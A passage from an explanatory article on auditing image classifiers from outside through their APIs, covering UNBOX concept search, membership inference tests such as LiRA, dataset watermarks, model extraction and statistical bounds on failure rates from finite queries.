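|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A picture of a random object | 0.0002 | – | – | 0.0098 | Starting instructions |
| 1 | A brown dog on a lawn | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | +0.0006 | 0.0092 | Better, change a lot |
| 2 | A husky running through snow | 0.0060 | 0.0005 | +0.0055 | 0.0040 | Better, change moderately |
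| 3 | A husky asleep on a sofa | 0.0005 | 0.0033 | −0.0028 | 0.0095 | Worse, change a lot |
| 4 | Huskies pulling a sled through snow | 0.7200 | 0.0019 | +0.7181 | 0 | Better, change very little |

Once a prompt scores at least 0.01, as in step 4, UNBOX saves it and tests its meaningful words one at a time. For example, it generates a picture from the word "snow" alone and records the score. The five highest-scoring words become the description of the class. The feedback agent receives these words, the best prompts, and the last ten prompts with their suggested edits. The search ends when the classifier predicts the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps.

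In a test on ten classes, adding the record of good prompts and words raised the match between UNBOX's words and the class names from 0.50 to 0.90. One likely reason the record helps is that each step relies on a single picture, and the same prompt can produce very different pictures. In the DEXTER experiments, the classifier predicted "volleyball" for only about 55% of the pictures generated from the finished prompt for that class. With a prompt like that, the trend could easily go up or down by chance.

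### Results on 30 ImageNet classes

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes with two open classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. The 30 classes come from an earlier study of the internal features of an ImageNet network. For half of the classes, the five most important features were incidental to the object; for example, none of the five for "dog sled" included a sled.

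Of the three other methods compared, DEXTER uses the model's weights, while CLIP-Dissect and WWW use both the weights and a collection of pictures. The table lists results for ResNet50 first, then ViT. The columns show how well each method's five words matched the class name, common words in captions of the training photographs, and separate validation photographs of the class.

| Method | Class name | Training captions | Validation photographs |
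|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

The first two columns seem to report the share of classes that each method matched correctly, although the paper describes them as similarities. CLIP-Dissect and WWW involve no randomness, and all their values here are multiples of 1/30. Random words score 0.03, the chance of picking the right class out of 30. If so, CLIP-Dissect identified 23 of the ResNet50 classes from their names and UNBOX about 19, while on ViT CLIP-Dissect identified 8 and UNBOX about 15. CLIP-Dissect's lead of four classes on ResNet50 could easily be luck, but UNBOX's lead of seven on ViT is harder to dismiss.

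UNBOX does less well on the photographs. It is 10 points behind WWW on ResNet50, a gap that Carnemolla and colleagues describe as nearly closed, and 20 points behind on ViT. The true class names reach 0.90 on this test. CLIP-Dissect and WWW had an advantage, though, because they had used the same validation photographs to choose their words.

The test against class names is a good check of the method, but an auditor of a commercial service seldom needs its result, because an API that returns "waterbird" has already given the class name. The auditor wants to know what else raises the score, and a match with the official name gives little information about that.

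### CLIP-Dissect without the weights

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) is more useful to outsiders than the comparison suggests. It names a neuron in three steps, using a collection of pictures that need no labels. First, CLIP scores how well each picture matches each word in a list. The software then records how strongly the neuron responds to each picture. Finally, it picks the word that best fits the pictures that drew the strongest responses.

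The method's accuracy depends heavily on the rule used in the last step. Using cosine similarity between the neuron's responses and CLIP's scores, the method correctly named 15.9% of ResNet50's output neurons. A rule that focuses on the 100 strongest responses and penalises words that also fit many other neurons raised this to 95.0%. In both cases the method chose from the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

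For a neuron in a hidden layer, the second step requires the model's activations. But each output neuron corresponds to a class, and its response is closely related to the score that an API returns. An auditor with scores for all classes could therefore run CLIP-Dissect on the outputs without any weights. Softmax might slightly reorder the pictures, so the accuracy might differ a little. Sending the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would cost about $50 at a tenth of a cent each, and the auditor could use the returned scores for every class.

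The auditor needs suitable pictures. Accuracy fell to 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of everyday things. The method still gave the right species for 22 of 59 bird classes, although CIFAR-100 contains no birds.

In the UNBOX comparison, only one of CLIP-Dissect's five words came from the output neuron. The other four came from neurons in the layer before it, and WWW's words came from the same mixture. CLIP-Dissect's score of 0.27 on ViT therefore does not show how well it would do if all its words came from the output neuron. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that methods based on internal neurons transfer poorly to transformers, which may be true.

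WWW, by Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), also names neurons. It combines the names with estimates of how much each neuron contributes to a decision and maps of where each neuron responds. Those estimates and maps require access to the model's internals.

### Concepts in the outputs and inside the model

UNBOX claims in its abstract to offer insight into a model's "internal reasoning", but its method observes only how the output responds to pictures. The method can show that the waterbird score responds to open water, but not whether the model represents open water internally. A hidden neuron might respond to water without influencing the score, because the later layers ignore it. The score might also respond to water through thousands of neurons, none of which responds to water alone.

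According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the unit researchers study inside a network can be a single neuron, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts). *ConceptTracer* (2026) calls it a central question whether individual neurons respond to single concepts at all. *NeurFlow* (2025) looks for groups of neurons that encode a visual feature together and studies how groups in neighbouring layers interact. An auditor needs activations to study any of these.

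People can mislabel a neuron even when they can see its activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that some neurons are redundant or misleading, so it checks whether the proposed concept activates the neuron. Its concepts activated the neuron about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. An auditor can do the same check on a class output through an API by sending new pictures of the concept.

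Even when applied to outputs, activation maximisation finds an image that is enough to produce a high score, but the classifier may rely on other features in ordinary photographs. A dog sled classifier might give a high score to a husky in snow without a sled, and also to a sled in a museum without a dog. A search that stopped after finding the husky would not show that a sled alone can also score highly.

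### The Waterbirds result

To look for shortcuts, Carnemolla and colleagues changed the procedure. They started the search from "a picture of a bird" and raised both the target τ and the threshold for saving prompts from 0.01 to 0.9. The captioning model LLaVA listed five visual details of each high-scoring picture, and UNBOX ranked the details by how often they appeared. This produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

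The researchers tested these words by using them to retrain the classifier. CLIP compared every training photograph with the words for the two classes. A landbird photograph that matched the waterbird words better went into a group of likely exceptions. The researchers then trained on these groups with Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group objective. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 62.6% to 88.6% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 91.0%. With the true group labels, the same kind of training reached 89.9% in the worst group.

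The paper's table lists UNBOX as needing neither weights nor data, which is true only of the search. The retraining used the training photographs and their class labels, which an outside auditor does not have. The improvement also comes as much from the new training method as from the words. Anyone who knows about Waterbirds could have typed "water" and "forest" without a search, and the comparison does not include such a guess. The result shows that UNBOX's words separate the photographs well, but not that the classifier's scores were needed to find those words.

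### Associations from the language model and the image generator

Like SAIA's tools, UNBOX's agents and image generator have associations of their own. Once a prompt about diving has raised the score for "snorkel", a language model is likely to suggest coral and fish, whether or not the classifier responds to them. Text-to-image models can also draw concepts their prompts never mention, as Zheng and Fang (2026) write in *Beyond the Prompt*. If the generator puts water around every snorkel, a classifier that recognises only the mask and tube will still give high scores to pictures full of water. The generator can also hide a shortcut. If it draws snow around every husky, UNBOX may attribute the snow's effect on the score to "husky".

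Carnemolla and colleagues report that ResNet50's "snorkel" class often responds to water, waves and marine animals rather than to the snorkel. They based such findings partly on Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2017. Grad-CAM uses gradients to measure how much each internal feature map contributes to a class, then combines the maps into a picture of the regions that mattered. Because it needs access to the model's internals, an auditor with only the inference API would have to use a slower method such as RISE.

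Some of the examples are convincing even without Grad-CAM. ViT often predicted "space bar" for scenes of typing in which no space bar was visible, so the key itself cannot explain the prediction. But when the snorkel and the water appear in the same picture, only a further edit can separate their effects. An auditor could generate one image of a snorkel on a desk and another of a diver in the sea without a snorkel.

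The researchers argue that a poor match with the class name may reveal a real bias in the classifier. For example, a space bar class that responds to typing should produce words about typing. This is a fair point, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because both good and poor matches can then count in the method's favor. An experiment with a known answer would avoid this problem.

One such control is to run the same search on a model trained without the shortcut. The researchers could train one bird classifier on the usual Waterbirds photographs and another on a version in which each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water. They would then run UNBOX ten times on each, with the same agents, generator and starting prompt. If "water" appeared among the top words for waterbirds in nine runs on the first model and eight on the second, the word would come mainly from the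 search tools or from the birds' usual surroundings. If it appeared in nine runs on the first and one on the second, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. Training several copies of each classifier would guard against differences unrelated to the background.

An outsider can't retrain a provider's model, so this control tests the method rather than a particular audit. An easier check, which works for any service, is to repeat the search with the scores shuffled, so that the advice contains no useful information about the classifier. Words that still come up often probably reflect the language model's habits.

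The closest published experiment to the first control is in the DEXTER paper, where Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers on FairFace to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One training set overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older group, while the other was balanced. DEXTER generated 50 pictures for each class, and GPT-4o mini captioned them and then wrote a report on each class. The reports described the classes as biased or possibly biased for the classifier trained on the unbalanced set, and as not biased overall for the other.

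This is encouraging, but both reports on the skewed classifier also listed biases that nobody had planted, such as a preference for certain skin tones. The report on the younger class listed skin tone and facial features first and mentioned only a "slight focus" on men. Raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5, but they already knew which classifier was skewed. The experiment tested only one skewed and one balanced classifier, so it can't show how often the method would be right.

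Another test in the same paper shows how hard it can be to separate the generator's effect on the result from the classifier's. The researchers added visual cues from DEXTER's reports on the 30 ImageNet classes to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1% on average. They conclude that the cues reflect what the classifier uses. For "puck", the share rose from 0% to 79% when the prompt mentioned ice hockey. The classifier may rely on the hockey scene, but Stable Diffusion may also be much better at drawing a hockey puck when the prompt mentions hockey.

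### Features that are hard to name

UNBOX can find only what a prompt can describe. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it fails on the class "howler monkey". Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys show dense leaves with subtle textures and shapes that are hard to put into words, so changing the prompt has little effect on the score, and the search moves back and forth without settling.

The image generator could also be part of the problem. In the DEXTER experiments, which used a different generator and classifier, the classifier recognised none of the 100 pictures generated from the prompt "a picture of a howler monkey". Testing the classifier on photographs of the real animal would help separate the two explanations. If it recognises them, the generated pictures probably lack something it relies on.

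The same limit applies to many possible shortcuts. A bird classifier might respond to the faint outline left when software pastes a bird onto a new background. No ordinary prompt would make a generator produce that outline, so a search that returned only sensible words would not rule out this shortcut. Tests that change colour, blur or noise directly are better suited to such features.

### Cost and label-only access

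Each step of UNBOX takes about 15 seconds on two Nvidia H100 AI processors, so a search that reaches the 1,000-step limit takes four hours and ten minutes. Running all 1,000 ImageNet classes to the limit would take about 174 days, although many searches should stop early. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class on three H100s, or roughly a seventeenth of the processor time of a full-length UNBOX search. Queries are a small part of UNBOX's cost. At a tenth of a cent each, submitting 1,000 pictures costs one dollar, and the tests of single words add a little more.

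UNBOX needs a score for the target class even when that score is tiny. In the invented search above, the useful early changes were between 0.0002 and 0.006. A service that returns only its five highest-scoring labels, or drops labels below a threshold, would return no score for the target class on those pictures. The auditor could treat a missing score as zero, but the trend would then stay flat until some prompt happened to push the score high enough to be returned.

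With label-only access, the score is 1 if the service returns the target label and 0 otherwise. A search that starts from a random object would score 0 at every step, and so have nothing to guide it, until a picture happened to receive the label. The auditor could instead start from the class name. In the DEXTER experiments, an average of 64.7% of pictures generated from the class name alone received the target label, but for three of the 30 classes none did.

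To compare two prompts, the auditor would then have to generate many images from each and count the labels. With 100 images per prompt, the standard error can reach 5 percentage points, and a search of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 queries. Carnemolla and colleagues did not test UNBOX under these conditions or on a commercial API.

### Replications and rival methods

No independent team seems to have published a replication of UNBOX. The paper doesn't link to its code or include a complete record of any search, so outsiders can't easily check how the prompts developed. It lists human validation of the descriptions as a contribution but reports no results from it.

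Some newer methods require access that UNBOX does not need. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) introduces TEXTER, which identifies the internal features behind a prediction and uses CLIP to translate them into text. A sparse autoencoder makes its explanations easier to interpret, particularly for transformers.

A faster search without gradients may also be possible. Zheng and Fang's method, EmbGA, looks for concepts that appear in a set of generated images but not in the prompt behind them. It represents words as lists of numbers, blends the lists of two promising candidates, and moves some of the results towards the lists for randomly chosen words. Zheng and Fang report that this is much faster than having a language model propose each candidate. They designed EmbGA to audit image generators, not classifiers. If it also worked with a classifier's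 scores, the search would no longer be subject to the language model's biases, but it would still be subject to the image generator's.

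## What outputs reveal about training data and weights

A person may want to know whether a company trained its face-analysis service on her photographs. The service's outputs can provide statistical evidence but not certainty, because different training sets can produce the same model. Membership inference is a test of whether a given image was in a model's training data. Most versions rely on the fact that a model tends to be more confident about images it trained on than about similar images that are new to it.

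### Scores with and without the image

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested classifiers trained by commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One dataset held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in it would reveal that they had been a patient. In their method, the tester trains shadow models to behave like the target. Because the tester knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can see how its outputs for those records differ from its outputs for others.

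A simpler test flags an image as training data if its correct label gets a high score. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. On equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training set, the test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images that the classifier fitted best, only 48% were from the training set. Some images are so easy that any decent classifier gives them a high score, even if it never trained on them.

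Carlini and colleagues therefore compare each score with what is normal for that particular image. Their method, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), trains many shadow models, half of them with the image and half without. It converts the score p for the correct label to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution, and calculates

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).

The numerator of Λ is the normal density of φ for shadow models trained with the image, and the denominator is the density for those trained without it. Suppose that for a gull photograph, φ averages 4 in shadow models trained with it and 2 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. These averages correspond to waterbird scores of 0.982 and 0.881. If the audited service returns 0.982, Λ is e², so the score is about 7.4 times as likely if the photograph was in the training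 data. For an easier photograph that gets 0.982 from both kinds of shadow model, the same score is no evidence either way.

A service that rounds its scores removes some of this evidence. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 are 6.9 and 9.2 on the φ scale, but both round to 1.00.

Training the shadow models takes most of the compute. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day in total. Few outsiders could afford to train even one shadow model for a large commercial model, and they would also need images similar to the provider's and a good idea of how the provider trained the model.

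### Rare members and false flags

Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 photographs, of which 1% were in the training data. The test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. It flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so a flagged photograph is about 50% likely to be a member. If π is the share of candidates that are members, TPR the share of members caught and FPR the share of non-members wrongly flagged, then

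share of flags that are right = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

If only one candidate in 1,000 were a member, about 9% of flags would be correct. The test also misses 900 of the 1,000 members in the original example, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a candidate is not a member.

Researchers now report the share of training-set members a test catches at a low false-positive rate, often 0.1%, because average accuracy can hide the difference between a useful test and a useless one. Carlini and colleagues compare two tests with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Only the first ever gives reliable evidence about a person. On CIFAR-10, LiRA had an average accuracy of 63.8% and the method of Shokri and colleagues 59.6%. At a false-positive rate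 of 0.1%, LiRA caught 8.4% of members and the older method 0.3%.

### Better training weakens the test

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier experiments attacked models that were unusually overconfident about their training images. They repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 models trained with more measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images. They also tried a different network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column applies the formula above to a set of candidates in which 1% are members.

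| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 10.3% | 51% |
| More measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 22% |
| The same, after training on ImageNet | 97.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

The models that leaked least were also the most accurate, so a provider has commercial reasons to train this way. In the equivalent of the last row for a traffic-sign dataset, the attack identified 0.11% of training-set members, which is hardly better than guessing.

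These figures assume the tester can set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members. An outsider has to set it using shadow models, and that threshold transfers poorly to the target. For the CIFAR-10 models in the second row, a threshold meant to flag one non-member in 100,000 flagged 33 on average, and the number varied widely between models. Which images the test flags also depends on chance. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times with different random seeds. Of the 4,833 images the test flagged at least once, it flagged only 367 every time.

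Access to the weights would not help an auditor much in telling whether an image was in the training data. According to Jebreel and colleagues, tests that use a model's internals are at best slightly better than tests that use only its outputs, because the strongest single sign of membership is the loss on an image, which can be calculated from the model's score for that image.

With label-only access, a tester can alter the image and check whether the label changes, since a confident prediction usually withstands larger alterations. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) reports that such tests performed about as well as the score-based tests of the time. However, those score-based tests were weak at low false-positive rates. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only tests have the same weakness and typically need many queries.

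### Models that describe pictures

A chat model returns text, so the tester needs another sign that it was trained on a picture. In *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask the model to describe a picture and use CLIP to score how well the description fits. They expect a better fit for pictures from the training data. In one example from outside the training data, the open model LLaVA-1.5 described a toy tractor in a backyard as a real one parked on a snowy road. In a trial with 300 pictures from the training data and 300 from outside it, a randomly chosen training picture scored higher than a randomly chosen outside picture 82% of the time.

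That is a clear difference on average, but the paper uses a lenient rule for individual pictures, flagging any that score above the average of a set of known non-members. If non-members' scores are spread evenly around that average, the rule wrongly flags about half of them. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about 2% of flags would be right, even if the rule caught every member.

The difference could also arise because the member pictures happen to be simpler, which would make any model's descriptions fit them better. A tester could check this with a captioning model trained on neither group. Other recent tests also need only text. *DistractMIA* (2026) calibrates its test on public photographs, and *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025) claims results comparable to those of grey-box tests.

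Differences between members and non-members have misled researchers before. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) cite a study of language models in which classifiers that never queried the model beat the published membership tests on several benchmarks. Their own experiment avoids this problem. They took 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject area and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They then repeated a late stage of its training. The published version of the model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents, so it shows how the model would have behaved without them.

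Even with this ideal comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Repetition helped a great deal, and for scientific papers the test began to catch most of the training documents somewhere between four and eight exposures. Combining evidence from several documents also helps. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% significance level would detect training on the collection 80% of the time.

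The exact figures may not hold for images or larger models. But averaging over many items reduces noise in the same way for images, so a hospital with thousands of scans should find it easier than a patient with one scan to show that a company used its data.

### Whether a membership test can prove anything

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers a data owner who wants to convince a judge that a model was trained on a disputed image. The owner has to show that the membership inference test would rarely flag a model trained without that image. Measuring this directly requires training such models, but outsiders don't know a commercial model's full training set or exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford to repeat the training.

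Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each. A tester can use images published after the company collected its data, but newer images may differ in subject and style. Choosing images from just before and just after the collection date makes the two groups more alike, but then the test covers only a short period, and the company may have collected from that source much earlier.

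An owner can also compare a published work with unpublished versions of it, but publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that never trained on the books would still treat this name as more familiar than the others on the list, because so many web pages discuss the books. A well-known photograph can also inspire crops, copies and imitations. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A test might therefore flag one photograph of a gull when the model had trained only on another from the same series.

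No published work seems to rebut the argument directly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that can be added to existing tests and guarantees a limit on the expected share of flags that are false. If the method depends on a sample of known non-members, the objection about unlike images also applies to that sample. The argument also concerns proof, and an auditor may need less than proof. Jebreel and colleagues note that uncertain flags can still help identify cases to investigate further, for example by requesting the provider's records.

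### Images marked in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence as sound, including random marks that the owner adds before publication. Suppose a photographer picks one of 1,000 faint patterns at random and adds it to her pictures. She later measures how strongly a model responds to each of the 1,000 patterns. If the model did not train on her pictures, her pattern is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, the chance that the true pattern ranks among the top k of N by luck is at most k/N. This holds however the company trained its model, as long as her choice of pattern did not influence the other images in the training set.

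In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested a related idea on ImageNet. They generated images of random noise, called keys, and assigned each a random label. They then slightly altered one in 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that a model trained on the collection would tend to give the keys their assigned labels, even though the keys were not in the training data. To check a model, the dataset's owner sends it ten keys and counts how often the assigned label is among the model's top ten predictions. With 1,000 possible labels, each key's label has a 1% chance of appearing there by luck.

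When the suspect model used the same type of network and training procedure as the owner's model, an average of 87.5% of the keys succeeded. An unrelated model would get nine successes out of ten by chance about once in 10¹⁷ tests. When the two training procedures altered images in different ways, 15% or 32.5% of the keys succeeded, depending on which model used which procedure. When the type of network differed too, 7.5% to 12.5% succeeded. That is about one key in ten, and an unrelated model has nearly a 10% chance of at least one success. The paper reports stronger significance levels because it pools four training runs, but an auditor usually has only one model to test.

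The marks also had almost no effect when the owner altered only one photograph in 10,000, and most photographers' work would make up a smaller share than that of a modern training set. Some earlier schemes need more from the API. According to *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), its own marks require the probability of the predicted label, and another method, radioactive data, requires the scores for all classes. *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022) reproduced radioactive data and detected the marks through outputs alone in every dataset it tried, without flagging a model trained on unmarked images. None of these schemes helps an auditor who arrives after the company has trained its model.

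### Copying a model through its API

An outsider can also train a model on an API's answers to imitate the model behind it. The imitation is called a surrogate model, and security researchers call the process model extraction. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues gave the first formal account of model extraction in 2016 and closely copied linear models, decision trees and shallow networks with a moderate number of queries. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for deeper image classifiers a year later. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz report making a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30, which would buy 30,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each.

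The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on what the API returns. *Caliber* (2026) explains that scores for all classes also show which classes the model treats as similar, so training a surrogate takes far fewer queries than with labels alone. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that label-only copying can still work with more queries.

A surrogate gives an auditor access to weights and gradients, so the auditor could, for example, run DEXTER on it, which is impossible through the original API. But the results describe the surrogate, which may differ from the target. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, treats a surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target as different goals, and even high agreement can be misleading.

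Suppose a bird classifier decides entirely by the background, and a surrogate decides entirely by the bird. If 95% of the birds in a set of photographs appear over their usual background, as in Waterbirds, the two models agree 95% of the time. The surrogate looks like an excellent copy, but it lacks the shortcut and gives the opposite answer for every gull over a forest. A surrogate can also learn a shortcut that the original never had. An auditor can reduce these risks by including unusual combinations in the queries, but has to know which ones to include. An auditor who suspects a problem because of a surrogate's behavior therefore needs to test the original for it, for example with a set of counterfactual pairs.

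Agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the original's is even weaker evidence about internal features. If the two models gave the same answer for every image, their hidden units could still differ.

### Recovering the weights themselves

An auditor can work out the weights of a very simple model exactly from its outputs. Each unrounded output of a linear classifier gives one equation for its weights and constant. If the classifier takes colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, 150,529 suitably chosen ones would give enough equations to solve for every weight and the constant. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls such methods equation-solving attacks.

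Researchers have also recovered the weights of small networks with a few layers, in experiments where they could choose any input and read the output to many decimal places. Even then, the outputs do not determine the order of the hidden units. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* mentions that researchers recovered part of the weights of commercial language models in 2024.

Deployed vision models are much larger. ResNet50, which is modest by current standards, has about 25 million weights in some 50 layers. A commercial service may also crop the picture, round the scores and omit the low ones. Nobody appears to have published a full recovery of such a model's weights through its API.

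### The make-up and history of the dataset

Property inference tests try to uncover facts about a whole training set instead of single images. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin-mining computers, whose behaviour could reveal whether those computers had certain security patches. An auditor of a vision model would more often want to know what share of the training photographs showed a particular group. Error rates are a poor guide to that share because they also depend heavily on the training procedure, as Sagawa and colleagues found with Waterbirds. UNBOX claims to recover training semantics, but by this it means the typical content of a class, not these proportions.

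Counting the images that a membership test flags does not give the proportions either, because unusual images are often easier to detect. Suppose 5% of the training images are unusual, and the test catches 20% of them but only 2% of the ordinary ones. Even with no false positives, about 34% of the flagged images would be unusual.

Other facts about the data leave no distinctive trace in the outputs. An auditor who proved that a company trained on someone's portrait would still not know whether she had agreed or whether the company held a licence. The annotators' instructions are equally hard to infer. If a service returns the label "pot" for a clay pot used to cool food, its annotators may have been told to name objects by their appearance, or they may never have seen such a pot used as a refrigerator.

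The cause of a bias is just as hard to establish. A gender classifier that fails on darker-skinned women may have trained on too few photographs of them, on wrong labels or on badly exposed pictures, or its developers may have chosen a training objective that gives little weight to small groups. Each cause needs a different fix, but an outsider could see the same wrong answers in every case.

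## What a finite number of queries can prove

Error rates and group gaps are testable properties, so an auditor who could send every possible image to a service would know them exactly. But a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of different images therefore has more than 362,000 digits, and every real audit covers a tiny share of those images.

One image can prove that a failure exists. If the service labels a photograph of a gull over a forest "landbird", the auditor can publish the file and the answer. An audit that finds no failures can show that they are probably rare, but not that they never happen, because the next photograph could be the first failure.

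### No failures in n queries

Suppose the service gets a share p of images wrong, and the auditor draws n images at random, independently of one another. Each image has a chance of 1 − p of getting the right answer, so the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor rules out every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

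(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers use the same bound for the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

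After 10,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. In a service that handles 10 million images a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million queries without a failure. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost about $30,000, and somebody would also have to determine the right answer for every image. A single failure among 10,000 queries raises the bound to about 0.047%.

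A service with a failure rate of 0.03% would pass a 10,000-image audit without a failure about one time in 20. If 20 auditors tested it and only those who found no failures published their results, readers would underestimate its failure rate.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software found no false candidates in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is therefore 0.077%, or about 19 false alarms in 25,000 similar searches. But the laboratory used about ten photographs of each volunteer, and errors may cluster by person. If the software fails on either all of a person's photographs or none of them, the test has only 401 independent cases, and up to about 0.75% of people could be affected.

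The bound also counts only the failures that the auditor notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a trial reports no side effects, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an image service, the equivalent question is whether the auditor's labels are good enough to expose a wrong answer. If the auditor and the provider's annotators both mistake one species of gull for another, the audit will miss those errors.

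### Images that the auditor did not draw

The bound holds only for images sampled the way the auditor sampled them, and only if the provider gives auditors and customers the same answers. Suppose 5% of customers' photographs show waterbirds over land, but the audit set contains none. The service could get every one of those photographs wrong and still produce no errors in the audit, so customers could see a failure rate of about 5% instead of 0.03%.

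An audit set that contains every kind of image, but in the wrong proportions, still gives a bound, though a weaker one. If no kind of image is more than r times as common among customers as in the auditor's draw, and n queries produce no failures, the failure rate for customers is below about 3r/n. With 10,000 such queries and r = 20, that is 0.6%. An outsider can rarely work out r, because only the provider sees what customers send.

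Sending more queries doesn't correct a biased sampling method. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors, each with a separate collection of examples, test a model together by sending 300 queries each per round. In one comparison, the true difference in the model's answers between Christians and Muslims was −0.228. When auditors could draw the same example repeatedly, small collections counted as much as large ones throughout the audit, and the joint estimate moved only from −0.151 after the first round to −0.157 at the end. When auditors drew each example only once, the small collections ran out, the large ones kept contributing, and the final estimate was exact. The usual confidence interval would not have revealed the problem, because it narrows around the wrong value.

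### Many subgroups

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person wears glasses, has a beard or is over 60, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the auditor spreads 10,000 queries evenly across them, each combination gets about ten images. Even if the model gets all ten right, its failure rate on that combination could still be 26%.

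To measure the error rate in one combination to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, the auditor needs up to

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 images,

or 394,240 for all 1,024 combinations. The 0.25 is the largest possible value of p(1 − p), which occurs at an error rate of 50%. If the auditor knows that no error rate exceeds 10%, 139 images per combination are enough.

Comparing two groups takes more images than estimating one group's rate. The variance of the gap between them is the sum of the two groups' variances, as *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) notes, so the same margin of error requires twice as many images from each group. If the auditor calculates 1,024 separate 95% intervals, about 51 will miss the true rate by chance. The table gives the numbers for several goals, all at 95% confidence.

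| Goal | Images per combination | Images in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each error rate to within 5 points | 385 | 394,240 |
| Each gap between two combinations to within 5 points | 769 | 787,456 |
| All 1,024 error rates to within 5 points at once | 1,650 | 1,689,600 |
| Each error rate to within 1 point | 9,604 | 9,834,496 |

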